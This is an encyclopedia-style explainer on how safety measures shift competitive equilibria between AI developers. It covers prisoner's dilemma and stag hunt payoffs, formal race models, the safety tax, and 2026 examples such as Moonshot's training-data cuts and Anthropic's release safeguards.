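# Equilibrium fluctuation in AI development: how safety measures change competition between labs

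## What an equilibrium between AI developers is

Equilibrium fluctuation is a shift in the pace of AI development and the level of risk at which competing companies settle after one or more of them adopts a safety measure. The phrase is a description rather than an established technical term, but it combines standard ideas from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

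Suppose a company finds a better way to test its models for dangerous behaviour, which makes each release less risky. The testing may also delay the company by a few weeks, or give it the confidence to release models it would otherwise hold back. A rival that notices may start testing too, or may use the delay to get ahead. The resulting risk to the public depends on all of these effects.

The question became practical in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026). The signatories acknowledged that no company was in a position to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

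### The developers and what they compete for

A developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the frontier of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are the best-known American ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, attributes 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China. Few companies can afford to take part, because training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. The small number of labs matters for the theory because each lab's decisions change what the others stand to gain. A lab with a handful of serious rivals therefore cannot ignore what one of them does, as a wheat farmer can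 with any other single farmer.

AI developers compete most visibly for revenue. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, a growth rate he found disappointing. He put the company's commitments to buy computing power, or compute, at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. A company with such large commitments probably has little freedom to let sales fall for a year.

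The other prizes depend on revenue and on each other. Compute trains the next model, a better model brings in customers and investors, and their money buys more compute and attracts the researchers who know how to use it. Being early is therefore valuable in itself. When Anthropic filed to go public ahead of OpenAI, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the reward for listing first as an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent. Some labs also expect AI to take over much of AI research, which would widen a lead further. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not reach that point.

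### What counts as a safety measure

A safety measure is anything a developer or regulator adopts to lower the risk of harm from AI. The category is wide. Bengio and colleagues sort current practice into four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Examples |
|---|---|
| Finding risks | Threat modelling (mapping how harm could come about); bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws |
| Judging how large they are | Tests for dangerous capabilities; audits; red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weak points |
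| Reducing them | Vetting users; monitoring systems in use; releasing a model in stages; if-then commitments, which tie stronger safeguards to stronger capabilities |
| Governing the process | Incident reports; published descriptions of how a company tested its model; protection for whistleblowers |

Safety measures also include safety research, outright limits on development speed, and technical safeguards such as content filters. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models.

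These measures affect competition very differently. Extra weeks of testing delay a release, while a bug bounty need not. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that delays may lose market share to a less cautious rival. They also find limited evidence on how well current practices work in the real world, so a measure's direct effect on risk is often uncertain even before accounting for competitors' reactions.

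### Best responses in a table of two labs

The simplest model of this competition has two labs, A and B, that each choose either to be careful or to cut corners. The numbers below are payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for a lab, based on everything that lab cares about. This can include avoiding a catastrophe as well as making a profit. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
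|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the choice that gives a developer the highest payoff, given what its rivals do. If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for cutting corners, because it reaches the market while B is still testing. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for cutting corners. Either way, A does better by cutting corners. The payoffs are symmetrical, so the same is true for B, and both labs cut corners and get 2.

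An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The only cell that meets this definition is the one where both labs cut corners, because a lab that turns careful by itself lowers its payoff from 2 to 1. When both labs are careful, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by cutting corners. When only one is careful, it can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by cutting corners too.

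Both labs would rather have 3 than 2, and both know it. Neither has miscalculated, and neither needs to be indifferent to safety, but neither can reach the better cell by its own decision alone. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used for the labs' position in 2026.

### A safety measure that changes the table

Suppose a safety measure raises the payoff of mutual care from 3 to 5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. For example, a testing standard might win over hesitant customers, but only if both labs follow it.

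| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A now does best by being careful too, since 5 beats 4. If B cuts corners, A still does best by cutting corners, since 2 beats 1. The table has two equilibria, one where both labs are careful and one where both cut corners. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt.

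The measure has therefore added a new equilibrium without removing the old one. Two labs that were cutting corners before the standard appeared can continue indefinitely, because cutting corners is still each lab's best response to the other, even though each would gain 3 points if they switched together.

This is also why we cannot tell from the labs' behaviour which game they are in. Both labs cut corners in the only equilibrium of the original table and in one of the two equilibria of the revised one. On its blog, the research group AI Impacts similarly distinguishes between many people building AI very fast and a situation in which going fast is the best selfish move. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that slows down alone is simply making a sacrifice, and persuasion will not help much, whereas in a stag hunt persuasion could be most of what is needed to get both labs to slow down.

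A safety measure can also remove an equilibrium, and it may be the good one. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrate this when the game is restricted to two developers that each play safe throughout or unsafe throughout. Two safe developers earn 59 each, and two unsafe developers earn 68 each. If only one plays unsafe, it earns 121.6 and the safe developer earns 5.4. But unsafe play carries a risk of losing everything, so its payoffs must be multiplied by the probability of avoiding disaster.

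If that risk is 70%, unsafe play against a safe rival is worth 30% of 121.6, or about 36. Safe play is worth 59, so it is the best response to a safe rival, and both playing safe is an equilibrium. Against an unsafe rival, unsafe play is worth about 20 and safe play only 5.4, so both playing unsafe is also an equilibrium. If a safety measure cuts the risk to 40%, unsafe play against a safe rival rises to about 73, which is more than 59, and the safe equilibrium disappears. The measure benefits two developers that were both already playing unsafe, because their risk falls, but it gives each of two developers that were both playing safe, and faced none of this risk, a reason to switch to unsafe play.

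In this game, mutual safety and mutual unsafety are both equilibria when the risk is between about 51.5% and 92.1%. Below that range, only mutual unsafety is an equilibrium, and above it, only mutual safety is. These figures describe an idealised game and are not estimates of the danger from any real system.

### Moving an equilibrium

With only two choices, an equilibrium can appear or disappear but can't shift gradually. Real developers choose among many speeds and levels of testing, so their equilibrium can. Suppose each lab picks a speed from 0 to 10, and its best speed is always 2 plus half its rival's speed. The equilibrium is for both labs to run at 4, because 2 plus half of 4 is 4, which makes each lab's speed the best response to the other's.

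Suppose next that a safety measure makes speed less dangerous for the lab that chooses it, and each lab's best speed becomes 3 plus half its rival's. The new equilibrium is 6. The measure alone gives each lab a reason to go only 1 point faster, but each also responds to the other's acceleration, so both end up 2 points faster. A measure that made speed less worthwhile, so that each lab's best speed was 1 plus half its rival's, would have lowered both to 2. Either measure moves the equilibrium but still leaves only one. Whether the public is safer at speed 6 depends on how much the measure reduced the danger of each unit of speed.

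### Whether the industry reaches the better equilibrium

Labs may not be in a good equilibrium even when one exists. In the revised table, Lab A's best choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to Lab B being careful. If A is careful, it earns 5 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*p*. If A cuts corners, it earns 4 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + 2*p*. Being careful therefore has the higher average payoff when *p* is above one half.

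The same sum for the original table gives 1 + 2*p* for care and 2 + 2*p* for cutting corners. Cutting corners wins by 1 point whatever *p* is, so trust between the labs would not have helped, whereas in the revised table the better choice depends on it. If a further measure raised the payoff of mutual care from 5 to 6, the confidence needed to choose care would drop from one half to one third. The equilibria would stay the same, but the good one would be easier to reach.

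Arguments about whether anyone can slow down often depend on this point. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause by saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). That is best-response reasoning with *p* set at zero, and it is sound in both tables if *p* really is zero. But in a stag hunt the rival's choice depends on what it expects of the United States, so the two sides can change *p*. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, argues that the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control of the technology is high enough, and that the hard part is then verification and assurance, because each side has to be able to see that the other has stopped. Faster safety research may not be enough on its own to end the race. In the formal model of *Cooperating against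 Catastrophe* (2026), racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as developers can.

### Stability, and how rivals answer restraint

An equilibrium is stable if the players return to it after a small departure. In the example where each lab's best speed is 2 plus half its rival's, the equilibrium is for both to run at 4. If B moves to 5, A's best response is 4.5, B's best response to that is 4.25, and both speeds move back toward 4. The same equilibrium would be unstable if the labs reacted more strongly. If each lab's best speed were 4 less than twice its rival's, both running at 4 would still be an equilibrium, but if B moved to 5, A would respond with 6 and B would then respond with 8.

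The revised table has a tipping point of this kind. Suppose many labs meet in pairs and adjust to what they see. If 60% of them are careful, careful labs do better and more labs become careful. If 40% are careful, labs that cut corners do better, and eventually none are careful. An even split is an equilibrium, but an unstable one, since the smallest change moves the labs away from it. Mutual care and mutual corner-cutting are both stable, so labs return to either one after a small change.

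A lab cannot infer from an equilibrium's stability how its rivals will respond if it slows down permanently. Suppose each lab's best speed is 2 plus half its rival's, and B drops from 4 to 2 and stays there. A then slows to 3, and their combined speed falls from 8 to 5. That could happen if A was hurrying mainly for fear of being beaten. If each lab's best speed is instead 6 minus half its rival's, they again settle at 4 each, and the equilibrium is again stable. But when B drops to 2, A speeds up to 5, perhaps because B has left customers or a lead for A to take, and their combined speed falls only to 7. Economists call choices that reinforce each other strategic complements and choices that offset each other strategic substitutes. An observer who saw two labs running steadily at 4 could not tell which rule they followed until one of them slowed down.

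## Why competition lowers safety

The tables so far started with payoffs that already favoured one choice or another. Models of an AI race instead derive the payoffs from assumptions about what labs want, how quickly they can work and the consequences of carelessness. The models differ on who bears the danger and how valuable a lead is, but in each of them, under some conditions, competing labs take more risk than they would if they decided together.

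### Capability, safety and enmity

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several labs race to build the first powerful AI. Each lab's capability, which is how fast it could go with no precautions, lies between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each lab then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A lab's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the lab with the highest score wins. After that, only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

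Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A lab that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a lab does not mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A lab that would go out of business if a rival succeeded first has high enmity in this sense, even if the two labs' staff are friendly.

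Suppose every lab can see the others' capabilities, the leader is 0.4 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. The leader can set its safety at 0.8 and still win. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, for a payoff of about 0.4. It would also get 0.4 by losing (half of 0.8), so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety of 0.9, the runner-up could win with a safety of almost 0.5, for a payoff higher than the 0.45 it would get by losing. The leader's safety in equilibrium is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.4 and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 60%.

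The other important quantity is μ. When μ is high, labs differ so much in capability that skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins. When μ is close to 0, skimping determines who wins, and the only equilibrium is for every lab to take no precautions.

### What labs know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues solve the race for three states of knowledge. In the first, no lab knows any lab's capability, including its own, which could happen if nobody knows how hard the problem is. All labs then choose the same safety. Lowering it by a small amount raises a lab's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each extra chance of winning is worth safety times enmity. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the lab would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when safety equals μ/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1.

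In the second state, each lab knows only its own capability, and weaker labs take more risk. In the third, everyone knows everything, as in the example above. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What labs know | Two labs, enmity 1 | Five labs, enmity 1 | Two labs, enmity 0.5 | Five labs, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
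| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In the model, risk is always lowest when no lab knows any lab's capability, including its own. A lab that learns it is weak gains a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. Either of the other two states can be the safer one, depending on the parameters. With two labs and enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each lab knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public.

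Adding labs raises the risk in nearly every case. The exception is when each lab knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two labs to 0.5% with five, because only weak labs take risks and the winner among many labs is rarely weak.

The result about information has attracted attention because it seems to count against openness between labs, but it depends on the original model's assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) instead lets the chance of winning rise gradually with the lead. Labs that learn about their rivals may then find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are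 very decisive. The original model also ignores any danger from the losers' systems. When the 2024 paper includes that danger, the race becomes riskier, partly because the labs that fall behind skimp most on safety, and partly because each lab can rely on the others' caution.

### When unsafe play spreads

In the race described so far, a lab chooses its safety once. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divide the race into rounds, and in each round a lab plays either SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE costs *c*. Playing UNSAFE is free and moves the lab forward *s* times as fast. The two labs share a benefit *b* from the products they sell along the way, in proportion to their speed. With probability *d*, others discover an unsafe lab's conduct, and it earns nothing in that round. The payoffs to the lab in each row are as follows, with values in brackets for *b* = 4, *c*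 = 1, *s* = 1.5 and no detection:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | *b*/2 − *c* (1) | (1 − *d*)*b*/(*s* + 1) + *db* − *c* (0.6) |
| **UNSAFE** | (1 − *d*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) (2.4) | (1 − *d*²)*b*/2 (2) |

On these numbers, UNSAFE is better even if both labs choose it, but an unsafe lab risks a setback that can wipe out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is *q* for a lab that is always unsafe, and proportionally lower for one that is unsafe only some of the time.

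When the prize is near, it matters more than the payoffs from each round. Suppose a safe lab needs 100 rounds to reach a prize of 10,000, and an unsafe lab runs a 60% risk of a setback. Two safe labs split the prize and average 51 a round each. An unsafe lab facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time. After allowing for the risk of a setback, it averages about 61 a round, while the safe lab gets 0.6. Two unsafe labs average about 31 each. These payoffs form the same prisoner's dilemma as in the first table, but here they follow from the speed, the prize and the risk.

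When the prize dominates, two safe labs do better than two unsafe ones if *q* is above 1 − 1/*s*, because the unsafe labs reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *q*. With *s* at 1.5, the threshold is 33%.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well, to model whether labs will play safe. In a population split evenly between safe and unsafe labs, a safe lab shares the prize when its rival is also safe and gets almost nothing when its rival is unsafe. An unsafe lab wins the whole prize from safe rivals and splits it with unsafe ones. Safe play spreads only when *q* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe play takes over even though every lab would earn more if all were safe. As the number of labs grows beyond two, this range widens until safe play no longer spreads by itself at any level of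 risk, because a single unsafe lab can take the prize from all the others.

Han and colleagues conclude that below 33%, unsafe play is best for everyone and regulation would do harm. That conclusion deserves some caution because "everyone" means the population of labs, and their average payoff leaves out effects on the public.

If the prize is a million rounds away, what labs earn in each round matters far more than when it is close, and so does the chance of getting caught. At that distance, safe behavior spreads at any level of risk if others detect unsafe behavior half the time. The same labs with the same technology can therefore behave very differently depending on how close they believe the prize is.

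How often labs play unsafe also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the race on networks in which each lab competes only with its neighbours. A regular grid changed almost nothing, but unsafe play became much less common when a few labs had many connections and most had few. There are few frontier labs and nearly all compete with one another, so the original model probably fits them better than these unequal networks do.

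People who play the game do not follow the thresholds closely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han had 338 participants race in pairs with a maximum setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. They expected less unsafe play at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. Players were more likely to play unsafely when they were behind, and after their rival had played unsafely. These last two findings are tentative because they come from exploratory analyses that Domingos and Han ran after the planned comparisons had failed, but they suggest that rivalry influenced players more than the size of the risk did.

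### Racing for something with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, treat the same trade-off as a budgeting problem. Labs are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive work at or above the human level. Each lab divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI.

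In this model, adding labs makes the race more dangerous even if they bring no new resources. A single company with all the industry's resources could spend on safety without worrying that a rival would overtake it. If the same resources are split among five companies, each has four rivals to beat, so more of the total goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

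Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the labs below a critical market size and a negative one above it, but they race even when it is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a lab suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the lab that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every lab, and the chance of catastrophe is 60% whichever lab builds AGI first. The expected value of being first is 40 − 60, or −20, so every lab would prefer that nobody built it. But a lab that drops out while the others continue faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of gaining from safe AGI, so its expected value is −60, which is 40 lower than the value of being first.

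If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 1,000, the two payoffs become −560 and −600, and the difference is still 40. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the same cancellation for the decision of when to deploy. Because the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, its size does not deter them from racing. If that is right, convincing labs that the danger is worse than they thought would not slow them down. The argument assumes that a lab's own choice does not change the chance of catastrophe. Where a lab's haste adds to the danger, as in Armstrong's model, the lab has some reason to hold back.

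Extra money or compute for each lab always brings AGI forward, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but its effect on the danger reverses at the critical market size. In a market with few labs, more resources can make the outcome safer because a lab can invest in both safety and speed. Limits on compute could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. The model also provides an unflattering explanation for why company leaders ask for regulation while they spend billions on the race. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that a rule can be in a lab's own interest if it also restrains rivals.

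### A race measured in months

These models show the direction of the competitive pressure, but not how much it speeds labs up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a race in months and percentages. It covers a takeoff period that begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its compute between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger. Gan fixes the safety share at 5% and lets each lab choose one capability share for the whole period. At a capability share of 50%, the period lasts 18 months. Halving this share to 25% extends the period only to about 22 months, because compute doubles every six months regardless of this share.

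The hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet, is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model, *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. A year of safety research at the baseline rate reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If *H* is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 gives a 75% probability.

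Going slower lets knowledge build up before each new level, but it also means spending more months at each level. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, *V*, which is the reduction in *H* from one more month of delay. In the baseline, *V* is positive and rises with speed, so a fast lab gains more safety from an extra month than a slow lab does.

Each lab tries to maximise

*e*^(−*H*) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*)

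The first term is the chance that the industry avoids a catastrophe, where *H* is the average of the labs' hazards. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. The second term discounts the payoff by *r* for each of the *T* months the lab takes to arrive. In the third term, *B* is the value the lab has whether or not it wins the commercial prize Π, and *p* is its chance of winning. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^κ, so κ measures how much being early matters. At Gan's baseline κ of 0.075, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

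Now consider whether one of *N* labs should accept another month of delay. The delay costs it *r* in discounting. It also costs κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* in lost odds, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In return, the industry's hazard falls by only *V*/*N*, because the other labs have not slowed down. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the racing hurdle, the value a month must have before the lab accepts the delay:

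*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

The threshold is much lower for a common rule that sets the same share for every lab. All the labs slow together, so the full *V* counts and no lab's odds change. The delay is worthwhile whenever *V* is at least *r*.

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half of the industry's value, the racing hurdle is about 8.3% a month. It has three parts:

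| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | *r* | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality, the danger from a lab's speed that falls on others | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(*N* − 1)π | 7.5 |

A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month as the industry would if it decided together. The consequences for speed and risk are large:

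| Regime | Capability share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule comes close to stopping capability research and waiting for compute to grow. It is the best common pace for the labs, but it may not be the best for society, because Gan leaves out the benefits of AI to customers and any losses beyond the labs' own. One lab that adopted this pace alone would achieve 27% of the reduction in risk. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves the hurdle unchanged because it sets no limit on speed.

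The contest between labs and each lab's failure to count all of the hazard it creates both raise risk, though the table of hurdles may suggest that the contest is nearly the whole problem. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after each lab counts all of its hazard closes only 39%. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds will accept more risk for the same prize.

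More labs again mean more risk. Two labs spend 11% of their compute on capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four labs spend 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% probability. Each new lab here brings its own compute, unlike the labs that share a fixed pool. In the main version, Gan keeps the industry's total hazard at a given pace constant as labs join. If each new lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

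### How far the numbers depend on the inputs

The 75% is a scenario input that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% capability share is also an input, and Gan chooses κ so that three racing labs will settle on it. The contest's 7.5%, which nobody has measured, is therefore the pressure needed to explain such a fast race despite so much danger.

Gan also runs the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule lowers that risk to about 4%, so the gap between racing and the common rule is 21 percentage points instead of 69. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, which is still about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The contest explains 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, so on average the hazard externality is the larger cause. If the probability of catastrophe at full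 speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the externality are enough to push labs past a 50% share and explain a fast race without the contest.

That lower range is plausible. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although an estimate for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one that allows for slower paths. The claim that racing is riskier than a common rule holds at both 75% and 25%, but whether the commercial prize is the main reason depends on which figure one believes.

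### Whether the winner takes most

All of these models give a large reward for coming first, and the results depend heavily on its size. In Gan's model, halving κ makes a lead count for less, which cuts labs' capability share from 50% to 8% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Doubling κ raises that probability from 75% to 81%. Reducing the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter has almost the same effect as halving κ.

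*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises race models for relying on a winner-takes-all contest, which AI development need not be. Shared safety tests, joint work to find flaws and agreements to spread the profits could all weaken the winner-takes-all pattern. A lot depends on whether a lead lasts, which the research organisation RAND treats as an open question in its model of two competing economies. RAND warns against overreacting to temporary leads, but also against missing the conditions that make a lead permanent.

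Labs could also shrink the prize deliberately. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to Armstrong's race: whoever wins gives part of any enormous profit to good causes. With an enmity of 0.8, winning is worth 1 and losing to a successful rival is worth 0.2. If the winner gives away half and every lab values a donated dollar at 60 cents, winning is worth 0.8 and losing 0.4. Losing is now half as good as winning instead of a fifth as good, so the effective enmity is 0.5. A leader that is 0.4 ahead can then raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.8, which cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 20%. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the pledge's weak point is enforcement, because a lab that won such a prize might be powerful enough to break its promise.

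### Whether safety has to cost speed

These models also assume that adding safety slows a lab down, at least at the margin. This is plainly true of some measures, such as extra testing before a release. Gan's model uses a fixed safety share, which removes part of the choice between safety and speed. A higher share makes racing labs go faster, but the risk still falls.

But customers also dislike unsafe products, so competition can instead raise safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing companies. For instance, a travel agency might use the provider's AI as a chatbot and lose money when it gives a customer bad legal advice. The agency can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training, which in Tsoy's model never makes the chatbot less useful. Fewer errors lower the agency's costs, which helps it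 take business from its rivals. The companies therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits.

Competitors here want to take business from a rival, as Gan's labs do, but they win it by being safer. Tsoy restricts the result to everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. This matters because an agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes, whereas a lab that raises the chance of a catastrophe would bear only part of the harm. Even for everyday errors, a model provider may invest too little in safety, because the companies that use its model keep some of the benefit.

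## What a safety measure costs or earns the developer that adopts it

Safety measures vary more in cost than they do in most race models. Some bring in revenue, and one of the best known helped create the modern chatbot. Whether rivals copy a measure without outside pressure depends largely on how much it benefits the developer that adopts it.

| Effect on the adopter | Example | Do rivals copy it unaided? | Likely effect on capability growth |
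|---|---|---|---|
| Costs performance or time | Leaving cyberattack material out of training | Rarely, unless the cost is small | Slows it a little |
| Permits a release | Filters that catch dangerous requests | Yes, if they would otherwise hold a model back | Speeds it up |
| Improves the product | Training on human feedback | Yes, quickly | Speeds it up |
| Wins customers, insurance or official favour | Safeguards for business customers | Only where the reward reaches the lab | Could go either way |

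Some measures belong in several rows. For example, a filter can make a model slightly worse, but the company may be unwilling to sell the model without it.

### The safety tax

The safety tax is what a developer gives up in speed, performance or money by making a system safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, credit the term to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and build it into a race model. Each developer divides its compute between performance and safety:

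performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = *A* × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

*A* and *B* are constants, and θ measures the tax. When θ is high, a stronger system is much harder to make safe. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 9 to 1) quadruples its compute and divides it in the same proportions as before. If θ is 0.5, its odds rise to about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If θ is 1.5, they fall to about 6.4 to 1, or 86%. So when the tax is heavy, cheaper compute makes a race between identical developers more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues also allow θ to be zero or negative, which could happen where buyers want only safe systems, as they probably do with self-driving cars.

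Developers seldom publish what they gave up by adopting a particular safety measure, but the Chinese lab Moonshot did in October 2026. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen requests and improve the screening later, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and they can remove any filter that came with it. Moonshot instead left material related to cyberattacks out of the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the uncut data scored 90.5% and the released version scored 81%.

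The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%, so the cuts erased only about a sixth of the improvement. They also left the model competitive at ordinary coding. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, it scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The measured loss was in a skill that most customers don't pay for, which probably made it easier to accept.

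Moonshot had other reasons to look careful. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes also examined K3 that summer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with cyberattacks.

The public got less from the cuts than Moonshot gave up. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, and attackers can use it instead. If it was the best open alternative, Kimi without the cuts would have raised the highest score within public reach by 4.8 points. Moonshot gave up 9.5 points to prevent that and fell behind DeepSeek on this test. The cuts gave DeepSeek no reason to make similar ones. The outcome would have been different if the two companies had agreed to make them together.

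### Safeguards that permit a release

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to cyber defenders and providers of critical software, about 150 organisations according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It said then that it hoped to offer such capabilities to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

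Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes the safeguards that made this possible. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cyberattacks, most requests about biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted partners can use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

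The classifiers also catch some harmless requests. Anthropic accepted this because it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Making the filters more precise would have delayed the launch.

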